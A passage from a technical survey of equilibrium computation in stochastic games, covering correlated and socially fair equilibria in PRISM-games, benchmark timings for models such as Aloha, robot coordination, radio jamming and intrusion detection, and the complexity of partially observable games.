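- c ≥ 2d (driver 1 obeys when told to go straight)
- a ≤ 2c (driver 2 obeys when told to swerve)
- b ≥ 2d (driver 2 obeys when told to go straight)

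The linear program maximises 12a + 9b + 9c, where the four probabilities are non-negative and add up to 1. The conditions for swerving imply a ≤ b + c, so a can be at most 1/2. The best solution is a = 1/2, b = c = 1/4 and d = 0, so the drivers never crash. Each driver's expected payoff is 5.25, for a total of 10.5.

This works only if each driver doesn't know the other's recommendation. A driver who is told to swerve thinks the other will also swerve with probability 2/3, and expects 14/3 from either action. If the driver knew that both had been told to swerve, they would get 7 by going straight instead of 6 by swerving. If everyone sees the whole signal, it can only switch between Nash equilibria, so here it can't raise the sum above 9.33.

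### Social fairness

An equilibrium with the largest total payoff can give players very different payoffs. In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) added correlated equilibria and a second selection rule, social fairness, to PRISM-games. A *social-fair* equilibrium minimises the difference between the players' highest and lowest payoffs, among all equilibria of the chosen type.

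Their example has three cars at an intersection, where car 2's path crosses those of the other two. In the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, whether Nash or correlated, car 2 yields and the others proceed, with payoffs (5, −5, 5). The fairest Nash equilibrium has nearly equal payoffs of about (−9.3, −9.9, −9.3), but these are worse for every car. The fairest correlated equilibrium uses a fair coin to decide whether car 2 or the other two go first, and gives each car an expected payoff of 0.

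To find the fairest correlated equilibrium, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the highest and lowest payoffs with "if … then" constraints. A linear program can't include these constraints, so they solve the problem with Z3, which is slower. A linear program is enough here too if it instead uses two variables, M and m, requires every player's payoff to lie between them, and minimises M − m. At the optimum, M and m equal the highest and lowest payoffs.

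### How much faster are correlated equilibria?

Computing correlated rather than Nash equilibria saves the most time in one-shot games. In the 2022 tests, finding the best Nash equilibrium of a covariant game with three players and four actions each took 598.5 seconds, and finding the best correlated equilibrium took 0.08. With eight players and two actions each, the Nash computation didn't finish within 30 minutes, while the linear program for the correlated equilibrium took 0.3 seconds. The linear program has one variable for every joint action, however, so with eight players and three actions each it has 6,561 variables, and the time rises to 22.8 seconds.

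For stochastic games, the speed-up is smaller. The table gives the time to check each model for the equilibrium with the best sum.

| Model | Players | States | Nash | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 2 | 2,778 | 2.2 s | 2.1 s |
| Aloha | 4 | 68,689 | 1,042.9 s | 58.8 s |
| Power control | 2 | 32,812 | 564.5 s | 177.9 s |
| Public good | 3 | 16,202 | 27.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Public good | 4 | 391,961 | 71.9 s | 35.3 s |
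| Investors | 3 | 83,081 | over 2 hours | 79.3 s |

This is probably because many states in these models leave most players without a choice, so the tool has few hard games to solve. The five-player public good game with two months took 38 minutes for a Nash equilibrium in 2020 and 5.2 seconds for a correlated one, although the correlated run used f = 4 instead of 2.9. Finding the fairest correlated equilibrium takes longer than finding the one with the best sum. It takes 23.3 seconds for the two-player Aloha model, and doesn't finish within two hours for a five-player version with 1.8 million states, where finding the best sum takes 82 minutes.

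In a one-shot game, the sum for the best correlated equilibrium is at least as large as for the best Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one. This isn't guaranteed over several steps, because the tool still fixes the values of later steps first, and a larger sum there can give one player a reason to avoid that part of the game.

In the Aloha model, users send in a fixed order under both the Nash and the correlated equilibrium with the best sum of expected times, so the last user waits longest. In the fairest correlated equilibrium, the signal determines who sends next. All users then have the same expected time, and the total changes by less than 2%.

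### What a shared signal requires

To use a correlated equilibrium, a real system needs a source of randomness that has access to the current state of the game and sends a signal to every player before each move. If this source fails, the players need a fallback strategy, and the computed values no longer apply. Some systems may not have such a source. Brice and colleagues mention sensors cut off from each other by a network failure, and components that are programmed together and then shipped to different places. Devices that compete for a radio channel would also need a channel for the signal.

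Members of a coalition can avoid live communication by storing the same list of random numbers in advance. They have no reason to hide their choices from each other, so they only have to keep the list from their opponents. The Aloha users can do this too, because it does no harm if everyone knows whose turn it is. But in the game of chicken, a driver who could read the whole list would know when the other was told to swerve, and would go straight. That equilibrium needs a trusted party or a cryptographic protocol to give each player only its own recommendation.

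## Which case studies are most expensive to check, and why?

One of the largest models that Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked, a version of the Aloha radio protocol, has 3.3 million states, and finding an equilibrium takes 40 minutes. The model of two robots on a 16-by-16 grid has about one fiftieth as many states, but finding an equilibrium takes 55 minutes because each game takes an average of 1.8 milliseconds to solve, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for Aloha.

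### Robot coordination

Two robots swap corners of a grid while obstacles push them off course. With unlimited time, both are certain to arrive safely in equilibrium on grids of side 4 or more. Under a tight deadline, one robot takes the diagonal and the other takes a detour. The 3-by-3 grid is small enough to work out why by hand.

With two steps, a robot can only arrive in time by moving to the centre and then to its goal. If both try this, they crash in the centre with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. Each robot has a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.14 of reaching the centre while the other drifts elsewhere, and then moving to its goal as planned. A robot that sets off along an edge has almost no chance of arriving in time, so both take the diagonal despite the risk of a crash.

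With three steps, a robot that first moves along an edge can still reach its goal. The table shows each robot's probability of success for each choice of first moves, with robot 1's probability listed first, if both play as well as they can afterwards. The probabilities are calculated on the assumption that a robot at the edge keeps to its chosen direction when an obstacle would push it off the grid.

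| Three steps left | Robot 2 takes the diagonal | Robot 2 follows an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes the diagonal | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.82, 0.68 |
| Robot 1 follows an edge | 0.68, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.75 |

This is a game of chicken. If both robots take the diagonal, either can raise its chance from 0.37 to 0.68 by switching to an edge. If both follow an edge, either can raise its chance from 0.75 to 0.82 by switching to the diagonal. In the two equilibria with the largest sum, one robot therefore takes the diagonal and the other an edge, and their chances add up to 1.50. The sum would be 1.51 if both followed an edge, but that isn't an equilibrium. If both could see a coin toss that decided who takes the diagonal, each would have a chance of 0.75.

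The robots are probably expensive to check because they have three moves in most states and often several equally quick routes.

To find out what players gain by not assuming the worst, Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed one side's best strategy against a hostile opponent, kept it fixed, and computed the best and worst results the other side could bring about. Compared with these results, the equilibrium improved the outcome for at least one side in every case study, and in all but one neither side did worse.

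### Aloha

In the slotted Aloha protocol, several users share a radio channel on which time is divided into slots. A user who sends alone succeeds with probability q, and the chance falls as more users send in the same slot. Each user has a back-off counter that goes up by one after every failure until it reaches a limit, b_max. A user whose counter is at k waits a random number of slots between 0 and 2ᵏ − 1 before trying again, so raising b_max from 2 to 6 raises the longest possible wait from 3 slots to 63.

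The model has three users, with user 1 on one side and users 2 and 3 on the other. In the version below, each side minimises the expected time until it has sent all its messages.

| b_max | States | Iterations | Time to solve the games | Time to solve the MDPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,111 | 54 | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 22,812 | 62 | 3.1 s | 0.8 s |
| 4 | 107,799 | 88 | 40.1 s | 4.5 s |
| 5 | 556,168 | 145 | 187.7 s | 35.3 s |
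| 6 | 3,334,681 | 256 | 2,396 s | 453.7 s |

Raising the limit by one doubles the longest wait and multiplies the number of states by between four and six. The number of iterations also grows, probably because longer waits delay the point at which almost every run has ended.

The largest model is still feasible to check because the users rarely have a decision to make. Each side has a choice in at most one state in 200. Finding the model's equilibrium takes less time than its zero-sum check, which needs 641 iterations.

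Deadlines reduce the solving time further. If each side instead maximises its probability of sending everything within 8 slots, the model with b_max = 5 has 2.2 million states but needs only 22 iterations, and solving the games takes 103 seconds.

In the strategies that minimise expected time, users 2 and 3 cooperate by letting user 1 send first. If user 1 fails, they let it try again only if it can do so immediately, and otherwise send their own messages. When there is a deadline, more time makes it easier for the users to send in different slots. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe a version with two users, where one lets the other go first. If that attempt fails, both send at once, because the deadline is now too close for waiting to help.

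Aloha takes longer to check in newer measurements. For the zero-sum property with b_max = 5, He and Parker report 4,667 seconds in 2026, compared with 318 seconds in 2020, for the same 343 iterations. Their model has four times as many states, the same number as the version with a deadline, so they may have used a model that also keeps track of time. The extra states account for only part of the increase, since the solving time grew almost fifteenfold.

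### Medium access control

The medium access control case study models the same kind of conflict, but its users have a choice in almost every state. It extends the two-user radio example from earlier sections to three users, each with e_max units of energy, and each transmission uses one unit. A user who transmits alone succeeds with probability 0.95. If two transmit at once, each succeeds with probability 0.75, and if all three do, each succeeds with probability 0.5.

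User 1 is again on one side and users 2 and 3 on the other. Each side maximises the expected number of messages that it sends in 25 steps:

`<<p1:p2,p3>> max=? ( R{"sent1"}[ C<=25 ] + R{"sent23"}[ C<=25 ] )`

The operator `C<=25` adds up the rewards over 25 steps.

The users must balance time against energy. One sender in a slot delivers 0.95 messages on average and two deliver 1.5, but two senders deliver only 0.75 messages per unit of energy. A third sender uses another unit without raising the average above 1.5.

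He and Parker report an equilibrium total of 26.10 messages when each user has 10 units of energy, and 34.35 when each has 15. These are the best totals that a single controller of all three users could achieve in 24 slots. With 10 units each, the controller would use 18 slots with one sender and 6 with two, for a total of 18 × 0.95 + 6 × 1.5 = 26.1. With 15 units each, it would use 3 slots with one sender and 21 with two, for a total of 34.35. The missing slot is probably the last one, because the model seems to count a message only in the step after its transmission. If so, pursuing their own goals does not reduce the users' total, and no other equilibrium can have a larger one.

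| Energy of each user | States | Time in 2020 | Time in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,591 | 65.8 s | 579.9 s |
| 15 | 33,886 | 193.3 s | 1,493.6 s |
| 20 | 78,181 | 394.8 s | not reported |
| 25 | 150,226 | 565.4 s | not reported |

The number of states grows roughly with the cube of the energy limit, because a state records how much energy each user has left. With a limit of 25, there are 26³ = 17,576 combinations of energy levels, and the model has between eight and nine states for each. User 1 has an average of 1.96 actions (out of a maximum of 2), and the coalition has 3.85 (out of 4). Each game takes an average of 0.15 milliseconds, about fifty times as long as for Aloha.

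Time per game falls as the energy limit rises, from 0.25 milliseconds at 10 units to 0.15 at 25. A likely reason is that users with enough energy for every remaining step have no reason to save it. Transmitting is then always better than waiting, so the tool can discard the other actions without calling the solver.

The 2026 times are about eight times as long, even though He and Parker used a faster processor and the numbers of states and iterations are the same. He and Parker don't explain the difference, which must come from how the newer version of the tool solves each game.

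#### When energy is just enough

In another version of this case study, each side maximises its probability of sending a target number of messages. User 1's target is s_max, and the coalition's is twice that. In some versions, user 1 also has a deadline.

| Energy | Target of user 1 | Deadline of user 1 | States | Time to solve the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | none | 14,723 | 96.2 s |
| 4 | 4 | none | 18,751 | 22.8 s |
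| 6 | 4 | none | 122,948 | 1,639 s |
| 6 | 6 | none | 138,916 | 93.6 s |
| 6 | 4 | 6 steps | 944,727 | 341.9 s |
| 6 | 4 | 12 steps | 1,745,001 | 961.8 s |

With 6 units of energy, raising the target from 4 messages to 6 makes the model slightly larger but the check more than 17 times faster. When the target equals the energy, a single failure makes the target unreachable, so the outcome is already settled in many states. The users do best by taking turns. With 4 units and a target of 4, user 1 succeeds with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and the coalition, which has to send eight messages, succeeds with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. These add up to about 1.48, the value He and Parker report.

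With 4 units and a target of 2, the reported sum is 2.00 after rounding, so both sides are almost certain to succeed. Many choices are then equally good or nearly so, and the solver tends to be slow in such cases.

Giving user 1 a deadline makes the model 8 to 14 times as large, because the state has to include a step counter. But the check becomes faster, probably because user 1 can no longer delay its transmissions without penalty, so fewer choices are equally good.

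Taking turns also remains best in a version of the two-user game by Santos, where even a lone transmission can fail. A lone transmission succeeds with probability 0.9, and two simultaneous ones succeed with probability 0.8 each, so the expected number of successes is 1.8 if the users take turns and 1.6 if they transmit together.

### Radio jamming

The jamming model also involves a shared radio spectrum, but one player is an attacker. Each of several channels is either busy or idle during a time slot, and it can change at random before the next. In every slot, a user picks a channel to send on while the attacker picks one to jam. Kwiatkowska and colleagues compute the highest probability with which the user can get at least half of its messages through, whatever the attacker does:

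`<<user>> Pmax=? [ F sent>=slots/2 ]`

This is a zero-sum property. Both players have to choose at the same time, because an attacker who could see the user's choice would jam that channel.

For four channels, He and Parker report a probability of 0.84 with 6 slots and 0.77 with 12. A user who instead maximises the expected number of messages gets an average of 3.23 through in 6 slots and 6.33 in 12, or just over half a message per slot.

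| Channels | Slots | States | Transitions | Time to build the model | Time to solve the games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 531 | 45,004 | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 12 | 1,623 | 174,796 | 1.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 6 | 6 | 1,061 | 318,392 | 2.0 s | 0.3 s |
| 6 | 12 | 3,245 | 1,240,376 | 6.6 s | 2.0 s |

The model has few states, but its largest version averages 382 transitions per state because every channel can change after every slot. Building the model therefore takes longer than solving it.

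The same imbalance appears in the larger models that Kwiatkowska and colleagues checked in 2018 with an earlier version of the tool. The model with 25 slots had 46,801 states and 6.9 million transitions. Solving the games took 43 seconds, but the preparatory search for states whose outcome is already certain took 145 seconds.

### Intrusion detection

The intrusion detection model goes back to a game that Zhu and Başar published in 2009. A defender has several libraries for detecting attacks, and each library recognises only some of them. In every round, the defender chooses a library to deploy while an attacker chooses an attack. An attack that the library doesn't recognise causes a certain amount of damage. The defender wants to minimise the total expected damage over a fixed number of rounds:

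`<<policy>> R{"damage"}min=? [ F r=rounds ]`

A small example shows why the defender has to randomise. Suppose there are two attacks, which cause 3 units and 1 unit of damage if undetected, and two libraries that each detect one of them. If the defender guards against the larger attack with probability x, the expected damage is 3(1 − x) from the larger attack and x from the smaller. The two are equal at x = 3/4, where the expected damage is 0.75 per round. If the attacker could see which library was running, it would always choose the attack that library misses, so the defender could do no better than guard against the larger attack every time and lose 1 unit per round.

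In the case study, each player has at most two actions, and the model has three states per round.

| Rounds | States | Iterations (both passes) | Time to solve the games | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 52 | 0.2 s | 14.58 |
| 50 | 150 | 102 | 0.7 s | 29.99 |
| 100 | 300 | 202 | 2.5 s | 60.80 |
| 200 | 600 | 402 | 7.0 s | 122.43 |

The damage figures are from the 2026 measurements of He and Parker, who solved the games for 200 rounds in 4.2 seconds.

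Checking takes longer with more rounds because both the number of states and the number of iterations increase. Doubling the number of rounds requires solving about four times as many games, although the measured time grows by somewhat less.

Most of this work is unnecessary. The round number is part of the state, so play never returns to an earlier state, and the tool could solve each game once, starting with the last round. For 200 rounds, it would solve 600 games. Value iteration instead recomputes every state in every iteration, which adds up to about 241,000 games. Long runs also add little information in this model, because each additional round between 25 and 200 adds about 0.616 to the expected damage. The result for 200 rounds can therefore be predicted from those for 25 and 50.

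Better modelling has already reduced the computation needed for checking. The 2018 model by Kwiatkowska and colleagues had four players, including one for the system and one for time. With 200 rounds, it had 4,781 states and took 71 seconds to check. Their 2020 version has only two players, the defender and the attacker.

#### Is there a nonzero-sum version?

The 2020 and 2026 studies check intrusion detection only as a zero-sum property, so neither reports equilibrium timings for it. This assumption is reasonable if the attacker wants exactly the damage that the defender wants to avoid. But a real defender also spends resources on monitoring, and an attacker may spend resources too or value targets differently.

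Researchers have studied nonzero-sum games of this kind without using a probabilistic model checker. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) models a detection system and an attacker in a wireless sensor network and finds equilibria by solving a nonlinear program, which can have several solutions with different values. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) proves that a Nash equilibrium exists in a nonzero-sum game against an attacker who moves through a system over a long period. The players take turns, and the game always ends within a fixed number of steps.

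The payoffs determine how much the zero-sum version misses. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) compares Nash equilibria with Stackelberg equilibria, in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds to it. If the defender can randomise and its loss is always a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain, both kinds of equilibrium give the same values, and the attacker gets exactly its value in the zero-sum game. A separate nonzero-sum check would therefore add nothing in this case, but it could give a different answer if the defender's losses aren't proportional to the attacker's gains.

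PRISM-games could check such a version with a second reward for the attacker. If the model still had 600 states and two actions for each player, the check should be fast.

### The slowest models in the benchmark

Two models outside these five domains are also slow to check. One is the trust model mentioned earlier, in which service providers share information about a user. Its largest version takes 6,762 seconds, the longest time in Kwiatkowska and colleagues' tables, even though the property is zero-sum. Merging the model's seven players into two sides gives one side up to 16 actions and the other up to 8.

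The other is the futures market, which has the slowest equilibrium check outside nested formulas. Two investors each maximise their own profit, and the market bars them at random. From 6 months to 18, the number of states grows 16-fold and the number of iterations almost threefold, but the solving time grows from 3.1 to 4,326 seconds. The average time per game rises from 0.008 to 0.25 milliseconds.

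A large number of equilibria can't explain this rise, because each investor has at most two actions, so a game has at most nine pairs of supports. Perhaps the tool can discard fewer actions before calling the solver when the investors have more time. The solver may also slow down over a long run, but this doesn't always happen, since the time per game falls as the medium access model grows.

The table compares the models using the 2020 solving times. It lists the average choices per state for each of the two sides.

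| Model | Property | States | Average choices | Iterations | Time | Time per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust model, 6 services | zero-sum | 714,849 | 2.6, 2.0 | 30 | 6,762 s | 0.32 ms |
| Futures market, 18 months | equilibrium | 467,497 | 1.3, 1.3 | 37 | 4,326 s | 0.25 ms |
| Robots, side 16, expected steps | equilibrium | 65,026 | 2.8, 2.8 | 28 | 3,272 s | 1.8 ms |
| Aloha, b_max = 6 | equilibrium | 3,334,681 | 1.0, 1.0 | 256 | 2,396 s | 0.003 ms |
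| Medium access, energy 6, target 4 | equilibrium | 122,948 | 1.8, 3.1 | 17 | 1,639 s | 0.78 ms |
| Medium access, energy 25, 25 steps | equilibrium | 150,226 | 2.0, 3.9 | 25 | 565 s | 0.15 ms |
| Intrusion detection, 200 rounds | zero-sum | 600 | 2.0, 2.0 | 402 | 7.0 s | 0.03 ms |
| Jamming, 6 channels, 12 slots | zero-sum | 3,245 | 3.2, 3.2 | 13 | 2.0 s | 0.05 ms |

### What the benchmarks leave out

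In the two-sided equilibrium checks, no side has more than four actions in any state, and no game has more than 49 pairs of supports. A game with eight actions on each side has 65,025. The benchmarks therefore do not test the step whose cost grows exponentially on games with many actions. A robot that could also choose between three speeds would have more actions than any side in these benchmarks.

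The tables also leave out most failures. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list models that they could solve within two hours, so the largest size in each series may be the largest that finished or the largest they tried. They give one time for each size and do not report how much repeated runs vary. They have published the models, properties and logs for the 2019 equilibrium experiments, so others can repeat those measurements.

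The modellers chose the success probabilities, energy limits and other parameters, and the studies don't compare their results with real robots or networks. The assumption that every player sees the full state is hardest to defend in intrusion detection, because attackers try to stay hidden. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) drops this assumption and gives the defender only a belief about the state, but it too treats the game as zero-sum.

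## Why do hidden states make equilibria so much harder to compute?

PRISM-games can solve a separate small game in every state because the players always know which state they are in. A network defender rarely knows the state, because it includes whether an intruder is already inside, and the defender sees only alarms, some of them false.

The usual model for such problems is a *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG). *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a game with simultaneous moves, like a CSG, plus a probability distribution over starting states and a set of observations for each player. After every joint action, the game moves to a random next state and gives each player an observation, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the joint action. Each player sees only its own observation,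 so its strategy maps its past actions and observations to a probability distribution over actions. A CSG is the special case in which every observation reveals the state and the joint action.

### One player and its belief

A POSG with one player is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The player can condense everything it has seen into a belief. If its belief is b, it takes action a and it observes o, its new belief is

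b′(s′) = Σ b(s) · P(s′, o | s, a) / P(o | b, a),

where the sum runs over all current states s. The denominator is the probability of the observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an intruder gets into a clean network with probability 0.1 per hour and then stays. In each hour, an alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the network is compromised and 0.1 if it is clean. The defender starts with a belief of 0.2 that the network is compromised. An hour later, before any alarm, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the alarm sounds, the belief rises to

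0.28 × 0.8 / (0.28 × 0.8 + 0.72 × 0.1) ≈ 0.76,

and if it doesn't, the belief falls to about 0.08. After another hour, there are four possible beliefs: 0.97 after two alarms, 0.62 after a silent hour and then an alarm, 0.44 after an alarm and then a silent hour, and 0.04 after two silent hours. The order matters because an alarm after a silent hour could mean that the intruder has only just arrived.

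The belief contains everything the player needs to choose an action, so a POMDP can be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The network has only two states, but the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so an algorithm that visits states one by one can't visit every belief.

If there is a deadline, an exact solution is still possible. The expected reward of a fixed plan is an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. Suppose the defender has one decision left, where reinstalling the system costs 2 and leaving an intruder in place costs 5. If the defender believes an intruder is present with probability b, doing nothing costs 5b on average, so the defender should reinstall if b is above 0.4. The best cost at any belief is the lower of two straight lines, 2 and 5b. With more steps there are more lines, but always finitely many. *Approximating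 the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) notes that their number can be exponential.

A simpler approach is to compute values only on a grid of beliefs, say those whose probabilities are multiples of 0.1. Each grid point divides ten portions of 0.1 among the states, so n states give C(n + 9, 10) points, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. Two states give 11 points and three give 66. A robot hidden in one of the 16 cells of a 4-by-4 map gives 3,268,760 points, or about 3.2 billion with steps of 0.05.

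The player may reach only a few of these beliefs. The defender who starts with a belief of 0.2 can have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different beliefs after ten hours, one for each sequence of alarms and silences. If a robot's moves and sensors involve no randomness, it is uncertain only because it doesn't know its initial state. Fijalkow and colleagues note that it can then reach only finitely many beliefs, however long it keeps going.

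### One player without a deadline

An algorithm can compute the highest probability of reaching a target in polynomial time when the state is fully observed, but no algorithm can compute it for every partially observed model. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that it is undecidable whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold.

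The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of symbols, moves at random between its states after each one, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether it accepts some string with a probability above a given threshold. A player who observes nothing faces the same problem, because its plan is a fixed string of actions and its chance of success is the probability that the automaton accepts that string.

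With hidden states, undecidability arises even with one player, and allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove it. With full observation, the undecidability results for equilibria needed several players and exact payoff ranges, and a small tolerance removed them in stopping games. When states are hidden, no algorithm can always tell a model in which the best probability is above 2/3 from one in which it is below 1/3, a result Fijalkow and colleagues trace to Condon and Lipton (1989). Cutting the game off after many steps doesn't work, because nothing forces the game to end.

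When rewards are discounted, play can be cut off after finitely many steps, and value iteration on beliefs can approximate the value as closely as desired. Madani, Hanks and Condon originally extended their undecidability result to approximation without excluding discounted rewards. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), restricts the extension to undiscounted objectives. The exact threshold question is still undecidable with discounting.

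Other objectives are easier. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, algorithms can decide whether some strategy reaches the target with probability 1 and can approximate the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching a target can be approximated in *posterior-deterministic* POMDPs. In these models, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so a player who learns the state never loses track of it. For example, a robot may see its position but not know which of two values the drift probability q has. It can learn q from its own movements, and q never changes. The defender's network is not posterior-deterministic, because an intruder may or may not get in during a silent hour.

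### Two players who see different things

The defender could update its belief because the intruder got in with a fixed probability of 0.1. In a game, the intruder chooses when to attack, so the defender can't calculate the new belief without assuming a strategy for the intruder. If that strategy is fixed and known, the defender faces a one-player problem. *Best-response play in partially observable card games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis) uses this to compute how to play against a fixed opponent in games like poker. But an algorithm that looks for an equilibrium has to find both strategies, so neither is known in advance.

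Even checking a proposed equilibrium is harder than in a CSG, because the algorithm has to solve a POMDP instead of an MDP to find out whether a player can gain by deviating.

A belief about the state is also not enough when each player has private observations. Suppose there is an intrusion with probability 0.5, and two defenders decide simultaneously whether to disconnect a server. A defender who disconnects gains 1 if there is an intrusion and the other defender also disconnects, and loses 2 otherwise. A defender who waits gets 0. Each defender's private alarm is correct with probability 0.8, whether or not there is an intrusion.

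When a shared alarm sounds, each defender believes with probability 0.8 that there is an intrusion. If one defender disconnects after every alarm, disconnecting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to the other, so both disconnecting after an alarm is an equilibrium.

If each defender instead has a separate alarm with independent errors, a defender who hears an alarm still assigns probability 0.8 to an intrusion. But during an intrusion, the colleague's alarm sounds with probability only 0.8. If the colleague disconnects on hearing it, the chance that there is an intrusion and the colleague disconnects is 0.64. Disconnecting then has an expected payoff of 0.64 × 1 − 0.36 × 2 = −0.08, so waiting is better. In the only equilibrium, neither defender ever disconnects.

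The belief about the state is 0.8 in both versions, but the best choice differs because it depends on what the colleague has heard. The colleague's choice in turn depends on what the colleague thinks the first defender has heard, and so on.

Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues avoid this regress by defining a player's belief as a probability distribution over pairs, each consisting of a state and a plan that the other players may follow from now on. A player treats the others' plans as part of the state. The drawback is that a belief has an entry for every combination of state and plan.

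The example also shows why solving one game per state fails. If the defenders could see the state, they would disconnect during an intrusion and wait otherwise, for an average of 0.5 each. But a defender who hears an alarm has to make one choice for both states, weighted by their probabilities, which depend on what the players did earlier. Backward induction starts at the end, before the earlier choices have been computed, but those choices depend on the values computed at the end.

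### Counting plans

One way around this is to treat each complete plan as a single action and solve one large bimatrix game. A deterministic plan fixes a player's first action and its next action after every possible sequence of observations. With two observations, a plan for k steps contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ⁻¹ = 2ᵏ − 1 decisions. If each decision has two possible actions, there are 2^(2ᵏ − 1) plans.

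| Steps | Decisions per plan | Plans with 2 actions | Plans with 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | more than 600 trillion |

The SMT solver already took 9 to 40 minutes on a bimatrix game with 16 actions per player. With two actions per step, each player has 128 plans over three steps, which gives about 10⁷⁷ pairs of supports.

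Listing all the plans is wasteful, though, because a player who randomises can instead choose a probability at each decision point, after each sequence of its own actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, four steps have 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 decision points, compared with 32,768 plans. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues mention a 1994 method by Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel that uses this idea to find equilibria of two-player games efficiently. The number of decision points still roughly quadruples with every step, reaching about 350,000 at ten steps, but this growth is exponential rather than doubly exponential.

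Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues reduce the number of plans in a different way, by building them from the last step backwards and discarding the useless ones:

1. Take the plans for k steps and combine them into all possible plans for k + 1 steps.
2. For each new plan, compute its value in every state and against every plan of the other players.
3. Discard a plan if, for every belief, some other plan does at least as well.
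4. Repeat step 3 for each player in turn until nobody can discard anything. Every discarded plan shrinks the other players' beliefs, which can make more of their plans useless.

The test case has two nodes that share a broadcast channel. Each node can store one message and decides at every step whether to send it. If both send, the messages collide, and each node then receives a noisy signal about whether a message got through. An empty buffer refills with probability 0.9 for one node and 0.1 for the other. The nodes share the goal of getting as many messages through as possible. When both buffers start full, the best pair of four-step plans delivers 3.89 messages on average, out of a possible 4.

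On a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory, a program that kept every plan finished three steps before running out of memory. The new algorithm finished four and kept only about 1% of the plans, or roughly 330 per node. Combining these into five-step plans would produce more than 200,000 candidates per node, so pruning gained about one step. A modern computer has far more memory, but the number of plans grows doubly exponentially, so the extra memory would add few steps.

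Discarding plans is also safe only if the players share a goal. Step 3 removes plans that are merely never better than the alternatives. In the bimatrix games of PRISM-games, removing such an action can lose the equilibrium with the largest sum of payoffs, and Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues warn that removing such plans may be undesirable when the players' goals differ.

### How hard the problems are in the worst case

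Complexity theory suggests that these difficulties come from the problem itself, not from poor algorithms. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether the players can achieve a given expected reward before a deadline not much larger than the model.

| Who decides | What they see | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| One player | The state | P-complete |
| One player | Noisy signals | PSPACE-complete |
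| Two or more players with a common goal | Each its own signals | NEXP-complete |
| Two opposing teams with at least two players each | Each player its own signals | NEXP^NP-complete |

NEXP contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it in exponential time. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved that decentralised control, where the players share a common goal, is NEXP-complete. This means that no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists, whereas for PSPACE-complete problems it is unknown whether one exists.

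The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether a square board can be covered while following rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The board's side length is written in binary, so a few dozen digits can describe a board with more squares than any computer could list. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues turn this puzzle into a game in which two players each receive the coordinates of a random square and have to name a tile for it. If they receive the same square, they lose reward unless their tiles match. If their squares are next to each other, they lose reward unless the tiles fit together. Neither player knows which square the other has, so they can only avoid a loss by agreeing in advance on a correct tiling of the whole board. Finding a good pair of plans therefore means solving the puzzle.

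The result holds even if the team could always determine the state by pooling its members' observations. In that case, the difficulty comes entirely from the members knowing different things. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2007), in *Competition adds complexity*, proved the result for the problem of deciding whether a team has plans that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever the opposing team does. Their algorithm guesses the first team's plans and builds a larger game in which every state records the full history. It then uses a solver for NP problems to check whether the second team has a reply that leaves some member of the first team without a positive expected reward. Their hardness proof needs at least two players on each team, and they left open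 the case of one player against one. Allen, in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, later obtained the same complexity for two teams of any size, under a particular definition of rational competition.

In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's problem, players use deterministic plans, and the first team's plans must work against every reply. Rock-paper-scissors has no such plan, but it does have a Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise. The result therefore shows how hard it is to find plans that guarantee a team's success, and doesn't directly settle how hard it is to compute an equilibrium.

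### When does an equilibrium exist at all?

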